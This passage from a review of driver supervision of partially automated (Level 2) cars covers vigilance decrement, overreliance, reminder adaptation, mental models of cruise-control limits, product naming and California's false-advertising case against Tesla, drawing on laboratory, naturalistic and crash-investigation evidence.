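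A viewer may miss a hazard because they can't tell it from an ordinary scene, or because they want more evidence before calling it a hazard. Kosovicheva and colleagues separated these possibilities by counting false alarms. When hazards were rare, false alarms fell from 8.6 to 1.4 percent of safe clips, and detections fell too. So viewers could still tell hazardous scenes from safe ones about as well as before, but had become more reluctant to report a hazard. In Greenlee's comparison with manual driving, by contrast, drivers using automation made more false alarms and got worse at telling hazards from safe situations. Expecting few hazards and watching for a long time may therefore cause misses in different ways, and a driver on a long motorway trip does both.

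Feedback was important. When viewers did not learn whether each answer was right, they missed 27 percent of hazards at 4 percent prevalence and 24 percent at 50 percent, which was not a significant difference. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, reanalysed the same data with ratings of how dangerous each scene looked and found a small effect without feedback. Nobody tells drivers on the road whether they were right, but Kosovicheva and colleagues suggest that drivers judge this for themselves. With good automation, a driver who tenses up behind a lorry will nearly always find that the car slows by itself, and so learns that there was no need to act.

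Greater danger only partly offset the effect of rarity. Song and Wolfe found that with full feedback, viewers missed even the most dangerous quarter of hazards at least twice as often at 4 percent prevalence as at 50 percent. These viewers were judging clips at home, not driving, and saw each clip for only a third of a second. *Safety in numbers* (Beanland, Lenné and Underwood, 2014) found a similar effect in a driving simulator, where people were slower to detect buses or motorcycles when that type of vehicle was rare.

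Automation whose reliability stays constant can also make people worse at catching its failures. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people complete four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation. The participants tracked a target by hand and managed fuel while an automatic routine monitored the instruments. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants in the constant group were substantially worse at detecting the malfunctions the routine missed.

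Some participants used automation whose reliability was constantly low, so the experiment tells us more about the effects of predictable automation than of highly reliable automation. Participants detected failures very efficiently when monitoring the instruments was their only task, regardless of how the automation behaved. This is a hopeful result for Level 2 driving, where monitoring is officially the driver's only task. But drivers also talk to passengers and follow directions, and they go far longer between failures than participants in a 30-minute laboratory session.

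A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. The Tempe operator had completed 73 runs, which is consistent with that conclusion.

### Seeing a hazard and acting late

Out-of-the-loop effects can appear even when drivers monitor automation only briefly. Lee and colleagues put 48 drivers in a simulator at the University of Leeds for four drives of about nine minutes each, half by hand and half with hands-off Level 2 automation. The drivers met a hazard or possible hazard about once a minute on a 30 mph urban road. The researchers had told them that the automation would not respond to any hazard.

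When a pedestrian stepped out or an oncoming car turned across the lane, drivers first looked at the hazard about equally early with the automation on or off. But with it on, they began to brake or steer 0.6 to 1.1 seconds later, which is roughly 9 to 14 metres of travel at 30 mph. Manual drivers often reacted before the hazard had fully developed, and were more likely to respond to pedestrians who approached the road and then stopped at the edge.

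Boredom is an unlikely cause because the hazards were so frequent. Lee and colleagues suggest that automation breaks the link between looking and steering. A person steering by hand constantly shifts their gaze between the near and far road, and what they see guides their hands. With automation on, the driver has to decide to act and then start a movement from rest. Some of the delay may also have been a reasonable choice, because participants had instructions to keep the automation on as much as possible. Easing off early for a pedestrian who might step out interrupts a Level 2 system, a drawback that manual drivers don't face.

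Keeping hold of the wheel may help. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers reacted faster to silent failures with hands-on Level 2 automation than with hands-off.

### The reliability paradox

If people watch a system less well the more reliable it becomes, some of the safety gained from better engineering will be lost through worse supervision. The number of failures that neither the car nor the driver catches depends on both:

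missed failures per year = miles driven per year × failures per mile × probability that the driver misses a failure

The numbers in this table are invented, for a driver who covers 12,000 miles a year.

| Miles between failures | Failures per year | Share the driver misses | Missed failures per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 120 | 1% | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 15% | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 30% | 0.36 |

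The system in the bottom row is a hundred times more reliable than the one in the top row, but missed failures fall only to about a third. In the middle row, the system is ten times more reliable than in the top row, but the driver is 15 times more likely to miss a failure, so the car and driver together are less safe.

Whether the middle row could happen depends on how attentive the driver was at first. Someone who misses 1 failure in 100 could come to miss a much larger share, while someone who already misses a third can at most triple that share. If reliability keeps improving, the number of missed failures must eventually fall, because nobody can miss more failures than occur. With the invented figures, a driver who slept through every failure of the best system would miss 1.2 a year, the same number as an alert driver with the worst system.

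At the miss rates in the dashcam experiment, viewers of 1,000 clips would miss about 37 of 100 hazards at 10 percent prevalence and about six of 10 at 1 percent. Hazards become ten times rarer but misses only about six times rarer. This rough calculation suggests that people's declining readiness offsets part of the improvement, but far from all of it. Song and Wolfe similarly warn that, in road safety generally, as hazards become rarer, the effect may make those that remain more harmful.

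Those clips can't be used to forecast what will happen in cars. A hazard in one clip in a hundred still means one every few minutes, while McWilliams and Ward cite an analysis of a partially automated car that needed its driver only once every 150 to 250 miles. A missed failure also doesn't always cause a crash, because a car that leaves its lane may move into an empty one. But the arithmetic does show that a carmaker cannot infer the safety of a supervised system from its failure rate alone. It also has to know how many of the failures drivers catch, and that number may change with every software update.

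### How far the laboratory resembles the road

Driving is more varied than Mackworth's clock test. Cabrall and colleagues listed 18 features of the classic vigilance experiments, such as rare signals among frequent distracting ones, and looked for them in 69 tasks from research on driver vigilance. Tasks that were part of normal driving had 36 percent of the features on average, compared with 64 percent for tasks like pressing a button at a tone. They concluded that the vigilance decrement and the published driving tasks have little in common. But the publications did not say whether another 46 percent of the features were present, and they gave a signal rate for only 21 percent of the driving tasks. The comparison is a good reason not to apply Mackworth's half-hour figure directly to drivers, but it is weaker evidence that drivers are immune to the decrement.

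Tests in real traffic partly answer the objection. In one that McWilliams and Ward describe, 22 people drove on a highway for an hour and pressed a button whenever they felt a small vibration. They responded more slowly with partial automation than when driving by hand, and slowed further in the second half of the automated drive. *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, by Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues, used a detection task in four cars with different Level 2 systems and also found a vigilance decrement with automation.

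However, noticing a vibration is different from noticing a stopped car. Other experiments in the review asked simulator drivers to look for particular billboards or red cars, which is closer to real driving, and found no significant slowing in their responses. The tests may also affect the attention they measure, since having to respond every few seconds can help keep a driver alert.

Drivers may do well enough once they look in the right place. Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues (2016), in *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving*, gave people visual tasks of various lengths before showing them a road scene. The time spent looking away did not affect how often or how fast they detected an imminent hazard ahead. Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, similarly found that the type of hazard had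 more effect on how drivers in a simulator took over than a conversation or a memory task did. An obvious danger straight ahead can get a driver's attention, but only if the driver is looking at the road. Vasta and Biondi found that drivers were more likely to glance away from the road with partial automation than without it.

Manual drivers' minds wander too. In the 2025 simulator study *Mind the road*, 28 people completed two one-hour drives, one automated and one manual. Their lane position became less accurate over time, as it does in ordinary long-distance driving. On a separate hazard-detection task, neither time spent driving nor automation had a significant effect on responses by itself, but responses slowed slightly over the automated drive and stayed about the same over the manual one. In one simulator experiment that McWilliams and Ward review, drivers reported more mind-wandering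 after automated driving than after manual driving.

These differences are modest, and someone who supervises a car for 20 minutes in busy traffic may watch about as well as someone driving it. The larger difference may be in what happens during a lapse. A manual driver whose mind wanders will soon see the car drift, and correcting it brings their attention back to the road. With lane centring on, the car stays in its lane, so the driver may not realise they have stopped paying attention.

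## Overreliance and misuse

Drivers also look away on purpose. After months in a car that has never left its lane, a commuter may decide there is time to answer a message, and will nearly always be right. This is overreliance: depending on automation without monitoring it properly, or using it outside the conditions its designers intended. It differs from the lapses of a tired or underloaded driver because the person has a reason, often quite a good one, for looking away.

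### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted the ways people deal with automation into four categories. Use is the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, so that the operator monitors it badly or makes biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that could have helped. Abuse is when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on people, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain.

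The technical meaning of misuse is wider than the everyday one because it includes mistakes as well as deliberate rule-breaking. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), describe people who inadvertently violate the assumptions on which a system depends. A driver who wrongly expects the car to brake for a stopped lorry is misusing the system, and so is a driver who deliberately tricks the steering-wheel sensor. Parasuraman and Riley write that abuse, in which designers or managers automate tasks without due regard for the effects on human performance, can promote both misuse and disuse. A finding that the driver misused a system therefore does not rule out fault by the company that designed it.

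Researchers use narrower terms for specific problems. Complacency is checking too little on automation that seems to be working. Automation bias is relying on the system's output instead of one's own judgement, as when a driver sees brake lights ahead but waits because no warning has sounded. Behavioural adaptation is an unintended change in how people drive once they have new equipment, such as eating lunch at the wheel because the car now steers. It can occur even when a driver understands the system and knowingly accepts the extra risk.

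Drivers are complacent only if they check the system less often than its failures warrant, since nobody can watch everything all the time. Cameras can record a driver eating at the wheel, but calling that driver complacent requires a judgement about how much checking would have been enough. Most owners have no way of knowing how often the system fails.

### How faultless trips teach drivers to look away

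Lee and See define trust as the attitude that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, and although people tend to rely on automation they trust, their workload and confidence in their own skill also affect whether they do. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, points out that a person can willingly hand over the driving but be unable to take it back, or distrust the car and still be able to intervene.

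Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust is more trust than the system's capability warrants, and distrust is less. Lee and See also describe trust by its resolution and specificity. Trust has high resolution when large differences in capability lead to large differences in trust. It has high specificity when a person trusts one function more than another, or trusts the same function less when conditions worsen.

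Specificity of trust is particularly hard for car owners to acquire. The Mustang Mach-E's cruise control, for example, follows moving traffic but at high speed does not slow for stationary cars. An owner who trusts the cruise control as a whole will find that trust justified on almost every trip, but it is badly misplaced when the car approaches a stationary one at high speed.

Suppose this owner has made 500 trips, about a year of commuting, without a failure. A statistical rule of thumb is that after *n* independent trials without a failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. For this owner, that is less than one failure in 167 trips. The owner has good grounds for trusting the car tomorrow, but the same record is compatible with about three failures a year. It also covers only the situations that came up on one road. If the owner never met a stopped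 car in the fast lane, the record provides almost no evidence of how the car would handle one.

Looking away reassures drivers because a failure rarely begins during any one glance. If the driver has to intervene once every 1,000 miles, then at 60 mph that is once every 60,000 seconds, and the chance that a failure begins during a particular two-second glance is about 1 in 30,000. The driver reads a message, nothing happens, and the driver correctly concludes that this glance was safe. But a driver who looks away for a quarter of the trip will, on average, miss the start of a quarter of the failures, assuming that glances and failures are unrelated. In fact, drivers tend to look away when the road seems quiet, which protects them from hazards they can see coming but not from a sudden error by the car.

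People who trust automation more aren't always worse at monitoring it. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which, when the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency detected 53.4 percent of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7 percent. One possible explanation is that trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to the evidence. If so, making drivers afraid of automation in general might do little to improve their monitoring.

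### What cameras show on real roads

To study drivers outside the laboratory, researchers have used in-car cameras to film people driving for days or weeks. In *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, Gaspar and Carney (2019) recorded ten people who commuted in a Tesla Model S on a busy interstate for a week. The drivers spent 74 percent of their glance time looking at the road ahead and 13 percent looking at the instrument panel. When Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, was on, their individual glances and their longest periods of looking mostly away from the road were both longer.

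Long glances away from the road matter more than the average glance length because a hazard has more time to develop before the driver looks up. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* draws on 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off in ordinary, non-critical highway driving. ScienceAlert reported that, in the category of glances that lengthened most, 22 percent lasted over two seconds with Autopilot on, compared with 4 percent with it off. Drivers also checked their mirrors and side windows less with Autopilot on.

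In *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, Morando and colleagues (2021) studied 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing highways. Immediately after they engaged Autopilot, their glances downwards and towards the centre screen increased by more than 18 percent, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32 percent. A vigilance decrement would take longer to appear, so these owners seem to have decided that they could stop doing part of the driving once the system was on.

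Owners have already had time to form habits, so researchers also lend cars to newcomers. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) gave ten volunteers a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires hands on the wheel. At first the volunteers behaved about the same with and without it. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement with Pilot Assist as at the start, according to *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. With adaptive cruise control alone, they showed such signs about as often as in manual driving, or less often, which suggests that automatic steering made the difference.

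*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) then compared this group with two more, for a total of 29 drivers. The table shows the share of highway driving time in which drivers handled a phone or the car's controls, ate, groomed themselves or did something similar.

| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
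|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the original ten) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

Groups A and B began cautiously, doing less besides driving with Pilot Assist on than when driving by hand. By the second fortnight they were doing more than when driving by hand. However, group B's figure of 24.7 percent comes from little more than half an hour of driving by ten people, and group A's overall difference from manual driving in those weeks was not statistically significant. Group A did take both hands off the wheel much more, for 6.2 percent of the time with Pilot Assist, up from 0.5 percent at first. Group B almost never let go of the wheel, but ate and groomed more and handled electronics less.

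From the start, drivers in Group C did other things for about a third of the time they used Pilot Assist. They drove more highway miles, and Volvo had updated the software so that the steering stayed engaged more continuously. Their training had also emphasised the systems' benefits, while the earlier groups had heard more about limitations. In the journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) suggest that people may adapt sooner if they spend a lot of time on roads where the system performs well. That is plausible, but the software, training and mileage all changed together, so the trial cannot show which mattered most.

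### Learning the rhythm of the reminders

Most Level 2 cars issue reminders when the driver seems inattentive, and drivers adapt to these too. In *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024), Mueller, Gershon and colleagues lent each of 14 people who had never used partial automation a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car inferred attention from small forces on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it showed a silent message and a flashing light, then added sounds. As a last resort, it slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

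Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 reminders, 98 percent of which ended at the silent first stage. Between the first and fourth weeks, the estimated rate of first-stage reminders rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while the rate of reminders that escalated fell from 4.2 to 1.5. The drivers had learned how long they could keep their hands off the wheel and how to stop a reminder. They usually nudged the wheel by hand, but sometimes used a knee.

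In the seconds around first-stage reminders, the share of time drivers had no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first. Drivers also looked away from the road more. They put their hands back about as quickly as before, but took them off again about a second sooner after the reminder ended. The reminders seem to have reduced long lapses but allowed more short ones. The net effect on safety is uncertain because Mueller and colleagues analysed only the moments around reminders and did not measure the effect on crash risk.

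Four of the 14 drivers accounted for all 16 lockouts, and one of them had 12. Three of those four tried to switch Autopilot back on during a trip in which they had been locked out. An average across drivers poorly describes someone like the driver with 12 lockouts, who may most need a safeguard.

Regular users reported similar habits in an IIHS survey that Mueller and colleagues cite. They tended to do things they were not supposed to do more often, and for longer, when the automation was on, and they believed this was safer than doing the same things while driving by hand. Many found attention reminders only mildly annoying but strongly disliked lockouts.

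The users' belief has some basis. Reagan and colleagues accept that, all else being equal, handling a phone should be safer when the car is keeping its lane and distance. But this assumes that drivers don't respond to the automation by handling the phone more.

### Evidence that owners stay alert

Drivers did better in a much larger set of recordings. *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by Lex Fridman and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and identified 8,729 "tricky situations" that could have led to trouble. According to Slashdot's *MIT Study*, which gives a slightly lower count of situations, drivers acted before the problem developed in 90.6 percent of cases and responded promptly in another 4.5 percent. The rest were classed as "other". The researchers recorded no slow responses and no missed situations.

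"Functional vigilance" covers both noticing critical signals and judging when to supervise the car and when to drive it. A driver who checks a phone on an empty straight and looks up well before the roadworks can be functionally vigilant, although a glance study would count this as inattention. The standard is reasonable because what matters is whether the driver acts in time.

The sample limits how far the result extends. The long-term participants were Tesla owners recruited through flyers, online forums, social networks and word of mouth. The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* argues that such enthusiasts would be likely to behave well in front of the cameras. The article acknowledges that its author's past friction with Fridman influenced the criticism, but the concern about self-selection is still valid. The researchers also looked for tricky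 situations around disengagements, so they could have missed a danger that the driver never noticed and that passed without a disengagement.

The data also contained no crashes, but the cars drove too few miles for many to be likely. They covered 323,384 miles, about 112,500 of them (34.8 percent) on Autopilot. By the same rule of thumb as before, finding no missed situations over that Autopilot distance is compatible with a rate of one every 37,500 miles. Drivers could be as vigilant as Fridman and colleagues found and still miss enough situations to cause a serious number of crashes across a large fleet.

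On these figures, a tricky situation arose about once every 13 miles on Autopilot. Fridman and colleagues suggested that the system's imperfections, and owners' experiments with its limits, may have helped keep drivers alert. If so, their result may not apply to a system that needs help far less often than the Autopilot of the 2010s did.

Other evidence also counts against the idea that drivers simply grow complacent. For the AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, researchers trained 30 people on one of five Level 2 cars, tested them on the highway and let them use the cars for six to eight weeks. Mental workload rose with the automation on, which may mean that drivers were paying more attention or that supervising was hard work. Reagan and colleagues describe a similar on-road experiment in which six weeks of practice lowered the workload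 of automated driving only on the simpler of two interstates. With practice, drivers may relax only on less demanding roads.

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026), the largest recent collection, covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. Wang and Zhou analysed 6,206 that occurred while the car was only keeping its lane or following traffic. In 65.6 percent of takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began to act while the automation was still on. This is weak evidence of anticipation, because the median lead was only 0.08 seconds and pressing the brake often switches the system off.

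A better sign of drivers' attention comes from comparing how the car approached the vehicle ahead with how a human driver would have. Wang and Zhou fitted a braking model to what drivers did after taking over, then used it to predict how they would have approached the vehicle ahead before the takeover. Drivers were more likely to intervene when the car was closing in faster, relative to the gap, than the model predicted, as would be expected if they were watching and became uneasy when the car braked late.

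In 2,031 of these interventions, the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off, and in 78.5 percent of those cases the time to collision then fell below its lowest value in the previous five seconds. Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, so a car 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has three seconds. In this example, it keeps falling until the driver brakes hard enough to slow by more than 3.3 metres per second every second relative to the car in front. Even an alert driver needs a moment to build up that much braking, so the fall does not prove that the driver had been inattentive.

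These recordings also cannot show where the drivers were looking, because the released data include no video of the cabin. The drivers used equipment based on openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and are not very typical of motorists in general. Because each clip centres on a takeover, the collection cannot show how often drivers failed to take over when they should have.

The two bodies of evidence can be reconciled. Drivers look away more and for longer with automation on, but they mostly choose their moments well enough to handle problems they can anticipate. The danger is failures that occur without visible build-up, which studies of this size will seldom capture.

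### The phone game in Mountain View

In March 2018 a Tesla Model X on Autopilot hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 70 mph on US 101 in Mountain View, California, killing the driver. The car had been in the carpool lane. Long Tail Pipe's *Tesla Autopilot danger from “passive vigilance” effect* (2020) describes an exit lane that splits off to the left at that point. Autopilot steered into the space between the two lanes and sped up. The driver did not brake or steer away.

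The NTSB concluded that a game on the driver's phone had probably distracted him and that he had relied too heavily on Autopilot. It also blamed the system's steering error and the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver. He had told family members that the car had veered towards that barrier on earlier trips, so ignorance of the problem does not convincingly explain his overreliance.

He may simply have chosen to play. Many people use their phones while driving without automation, and Reagan's volunteers spent 10 to 19 percent of their manual highway driving time on secondary tasks. Only the increase above a driver's own manual level can be attributed to automation. Matching this driver's phone records from earlier trips with the car's logs could have shown whether he played as much when steering by hand.

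A learned habit, by contrast, would grow with experience, begin whenever the system came on, and persist in places where the driver had reason to be careful. Playing a game while approaching a barrier that had already worried him fits that description, although the driver may also have lost track of where he was. The increase in groups A and B and the immediate change among Morando's owners also suggest a learned habit. The Drive quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, as saying that serious accidents almost always involve experienced users who have become complacent, but experienced users probably also drive most of the miles, which weakens this evidence.

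The car's design could also have produced the behaviour, by allowing long periods without hands on the wheel and not checking that the driver was looking at the road. This is credible because the drivers in Mueller's study adjusted their behaviour to the reminders. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to randomly assign similar new users to the same car with different reminder timings, and record their manual and automated driving from the first day. Differences between the timings would show the effect of design, while an increase in the behaviour over time under every timing would suggest learning. Drivers who used their phones just as much when driving manually would already have had the habit before they used the automation.

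No trial described here does all of that. The evidence so far favours a mixture, in which people already inclined to use their phones learn how much phone use the car allows. The NTSB's findings fit this explanation, but a single crash cannot confirm it.

### Drivers who switch the system off

Other drivers stop using automation that could help them. Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and explain that designers often forget how rare the real danger is. Suppose real emergencies occur once every 10,000 miles, and a collision warning detects all of them but also gives a false alarm once every 1,000 miles. Ten of every eleven warnings will then be false. A driver who switches the system off is learning from experience, like the driver who looks away, but loses its protection in a real emergency.

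Disuse was common in the Volvo trial. The 29 drivers steered and controlled their speed manually for more than three-fifths of their highway time, and used the automation less in the second fortnight than in the first. Reagan and colleagues think that some drivers tried it cautiously, decided it wasn't worth having and stopped using it. This complicates the figures on distraction, because if wary drivers stop using a system, the remaining users are more trusting, and the average level of distraction with the automation on can rise even if nobody's behaviour has changed.

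What drivers lose by switching off a function depends on the function. Reagan and colleagues cite field studies that associate emergency braking and other crash-avoidance functions with significantly fewer crashes, so drivers who turn these off lose protection. Reagan and colleagues consider it unclear whether lane centring and adaptive cruise control, which carmakers sell mainly for comfort, make drivers safer or less safe. A driver who turns off lane centring because the steering wanders, but leaves emergency braking on, has given up some convenience and may have judged both functions about right.

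## What drivers believe the system is doing

A driver who looks away, or who watches a hazard and does nothing, is usually acting on a belief about what the car will do next. Researchers use the term "mental model" for a person's beliefs about what a system does, when it does it and why. A driver's model has to predict what the car will do well enough for the driver to know when to step in, but it doesn't have to cover radar or software. Drivers build it from whatever information they have, including the product's name, the dashboard symbols and what the car has done on earlier trips.

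Drivers can misjudge the system in three ways. They may think it can do something it can't, such as brake for a stopped van at 70 mph. They may be wrong about which functions are on, which is called mode confusion, and wait for the car to steer round a bend after lane centring has switched off. Or they may be able to recite a limit but not expect it to matter at that moment, which is called an expectation mismatch.

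These problems have different remedies. Accurate information can correct a false belief about what the car can do, and a clearer display may prevent mode confusion. A driver with an expectation mismatch already has the information and may be looking straight at the hazard.

### The stopped car that cruise control ignores

Above 65 mph, the Mustang Mach-E's adaptive cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. The table, based on the NTSB's description, shows what this means for the driver.

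| What is ahead | Car's speed | What the cruise control should do |
|---|---|---|
| A slower car | Above or below 65 mph | Slow down |
| A car that the sensors saw moving before it stopped | Above or below 65 mph | Slow down |
| A car that had already stopped when the sensors found it | Below 65 mph | Slow down, if the sensors are confident that it is a hazard |
| A car that had already stopped when the sensors found it | Above 65 mph | Keep going |

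A commuter in a Mach-E may meet a queue on the motorway every morning. When the car ahead brakes, the cruise control slows the Mach-E and stops it behind that car. On slower roads, it may also brake for cars that were already standing still. After a few hundred such stops, the commuter will reasonably conclude that the car brakes for stopped traffic. This rule fits everything the commuter has seen, but it is wrong when the Mach-E approaches an already stationary car at high speed, which is when a mistake is most likely to kill someone.

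More experience makes the problem worse, because each successful stop adds to the commuter's confidence in the rule. The software also responds differently to a stopped car if the sensors detected it moving earlier, but the commuter can't see that difference from the driver's seat.

The limit is particularly dangerous when a car in front changes lanes at the last moment. The cruise control has been following that car, and the lane change can reveal a stopped vehicle that the sensors may never have detected moving. In both fatal Mach-E crashes that the NTSB investigated, another driver had just swerved around the stopped vehicle.

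Reading the owner's manual would not have solved this, because it left out the 65 mph cut-off. The manual warned that adaptive cruise control "is not a crash warning or avoidance system", but according to the NTSB, it also said that forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking could detect vehicles, including stationary ones, up to the car's top speed. A careful reader might therefore have trusted emergency braking more than Ford's own representatives did.

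Ford's worry that the car would brake for signs and bridges is justified. A Tesla driver interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* described the car braking from 80 mph to about 40 on an interstate, in perfect weather and for no visible reason. The driver then stopped using the system for about a month. False alarms are a reason to have the cut-off, but not to leave it out of the manual.

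A display that shows whether the car has detected the vehicle ahead might help, because drivers wouldn't have to remember the rule, but they may misread it. IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) describes two experiments. In one, 80 volunteers watched videos filmed from behind the wheel of a 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class, and half of them first had a brief introduction to the dashboard icons. Almost everyone could tell when the cruise control had detected a vehicle or adjusted the speed, but most people in both groups struggled to understand what was happening when a vehicle ahead was still out of the system's range.

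The NTSB attributed the two Ford crashes mainly to distraction stemming from overreliance, and the one in Philadelphia to alcohol as well. The crashes don't establish that a false belief about cruise control was to blame, because a driver who is studying the navigation screen will miss a stopped car whatever they believe. But a driver who believes the car brakes for stopped traffic will also think it safer to study the screen.

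### What a product name suggests

Most people hear a system's name before they use it. In *What's in a name?*, Teoh (2020) used a nationally representative telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers in 2018 to test what drivers infer from a name alone. Interviewers gave each driver the names of two of five Level 2 systems, chosen at random, without the brand or any description, and asked which activities would be safe while using each system.

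In an IIHS survey, 48 percent of respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using Autopilot. For each of the other names (Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist), the figure was 33 percent or lower. Substantially more people also thought it would be safe to text, read a book or look at the scenery with Autopilot than with the other systems. Six percent thought it would be acceptable to nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3 percent for the other systems.

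Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that did not warn drivers for taking their hands off the wheel, because it monitored their gaze with a camera. Yet people were more likely to approve of hands-free driving with a system that required hands on the wheel than with Super Cruise.

About 800 people answered for each name, so a gap of 15 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. But many of them probably recognised Autopilot as Tesla's product, and news coverage of Tesla may have influenced their answers as much as the word itself. The survey also covered the general public, while owners have had warnings from the car and some experience of what it does. The results are most relevant to people using a system for the first time, such as renters and people who borrow a friend's car.

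Other names can mislead too. In *Drivers' Perceptions of Functionality Implied by Terms Used to Describe Automation*, an online sample of drivers rated 13 terms on a scale from 1 (the human is entirely responsible) to 7 (the vehicle is), with separate ratings for steering, for accelerating and braking, and for monitoring. For several terms, the ratings did not match the technical definition. Separate ratings are useful because a Level 2 name can be accurate about steering and speed but misleading about who has to monitor the road.

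The experiment with "AutonoDrive" and "DriveAssist" comes closer to measuring an effect on behaviour, but its two groups also received different training, so the name may not have caused the difference in hands-off driving. The AAA Foundation's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020) concludes that information for consumers has to be balanced as well as technically accurate.

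### California's case against Tesla

California's Department of Motor Vehicles treated Tesla's naming as false advertising. It objected to marketing that had used the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" since May 2021. Tesla had also advertised a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge found against the company. According to the ruling, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026), the naming "follows a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

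The California DMV adopted the judge's findings on 16 December 2025 but reduced the penalty, according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturer and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturer licence suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the term "Autopilot" before the dealer licence suspension would begin. Tesla had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

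Tesla then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and kept both licences, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (17 February 2026). The company still disputes the finding. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* reports a complaint dated 13 February in which Tesla's lawyers argue that the DMV "wrongfully and baselessly" called the company a false advertiser. The lawsuit appeared to be undecided as of early December 2026.

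The California ruling was about advertising and does not show that the names made anyone watch the road less. This would be hard to show for Tesla owners as a group because they did not all learn about the system from the same place. In October, a federal appeals court decertified a class action over Tesla's self-driving claims for a similar reason. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports a lack of proof that every member had seen the same statement on Tesla's website. Tesla has also changed the name in Europe, which Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) describes as a step to help win approval there. Researchers could therefore compare new users in places where nearly the same software has different names. Any effect of the name will probably be smaller for long-standing owners, who have hundreds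 of trips to judge by.

### Watching the hazard and waiting for the car

Correct information and a watchful driver may still not be enough. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, who used very reliable automation that still needed supervision. DeGuzman noted that the classroom lessons in this study did not stop people from hitting an inflatable car. The main result comes from two of the experiments, with 76 drivers.

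In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021), 76 participants each spent half an hour supervising a Volvo XC90 as it followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h. The car only appeared to drive itself. A safety driver in the back seat controlled it, so the researchers could make the automation work smoothly until they wanted it to fail. Beforehand, 60 participants had detailed classroom training and 16 had written instructions. The researchers told all of them to supervise constantly, gave examples of hazards they would have to handle themselves, such as potholes and objects in the lane, and explained that they could steer or brake at any time. Drivers who looked away for too long or too often got a reminder, and 30 of the 76 also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

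The vehicle in front then swerved out of the lane and revealed either an inflatable car or a rubbish bag, about 60 metres and three seconds ahead. Drivers had been able to see the object briefly from the top of a rise about eight seconds earlier. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning.

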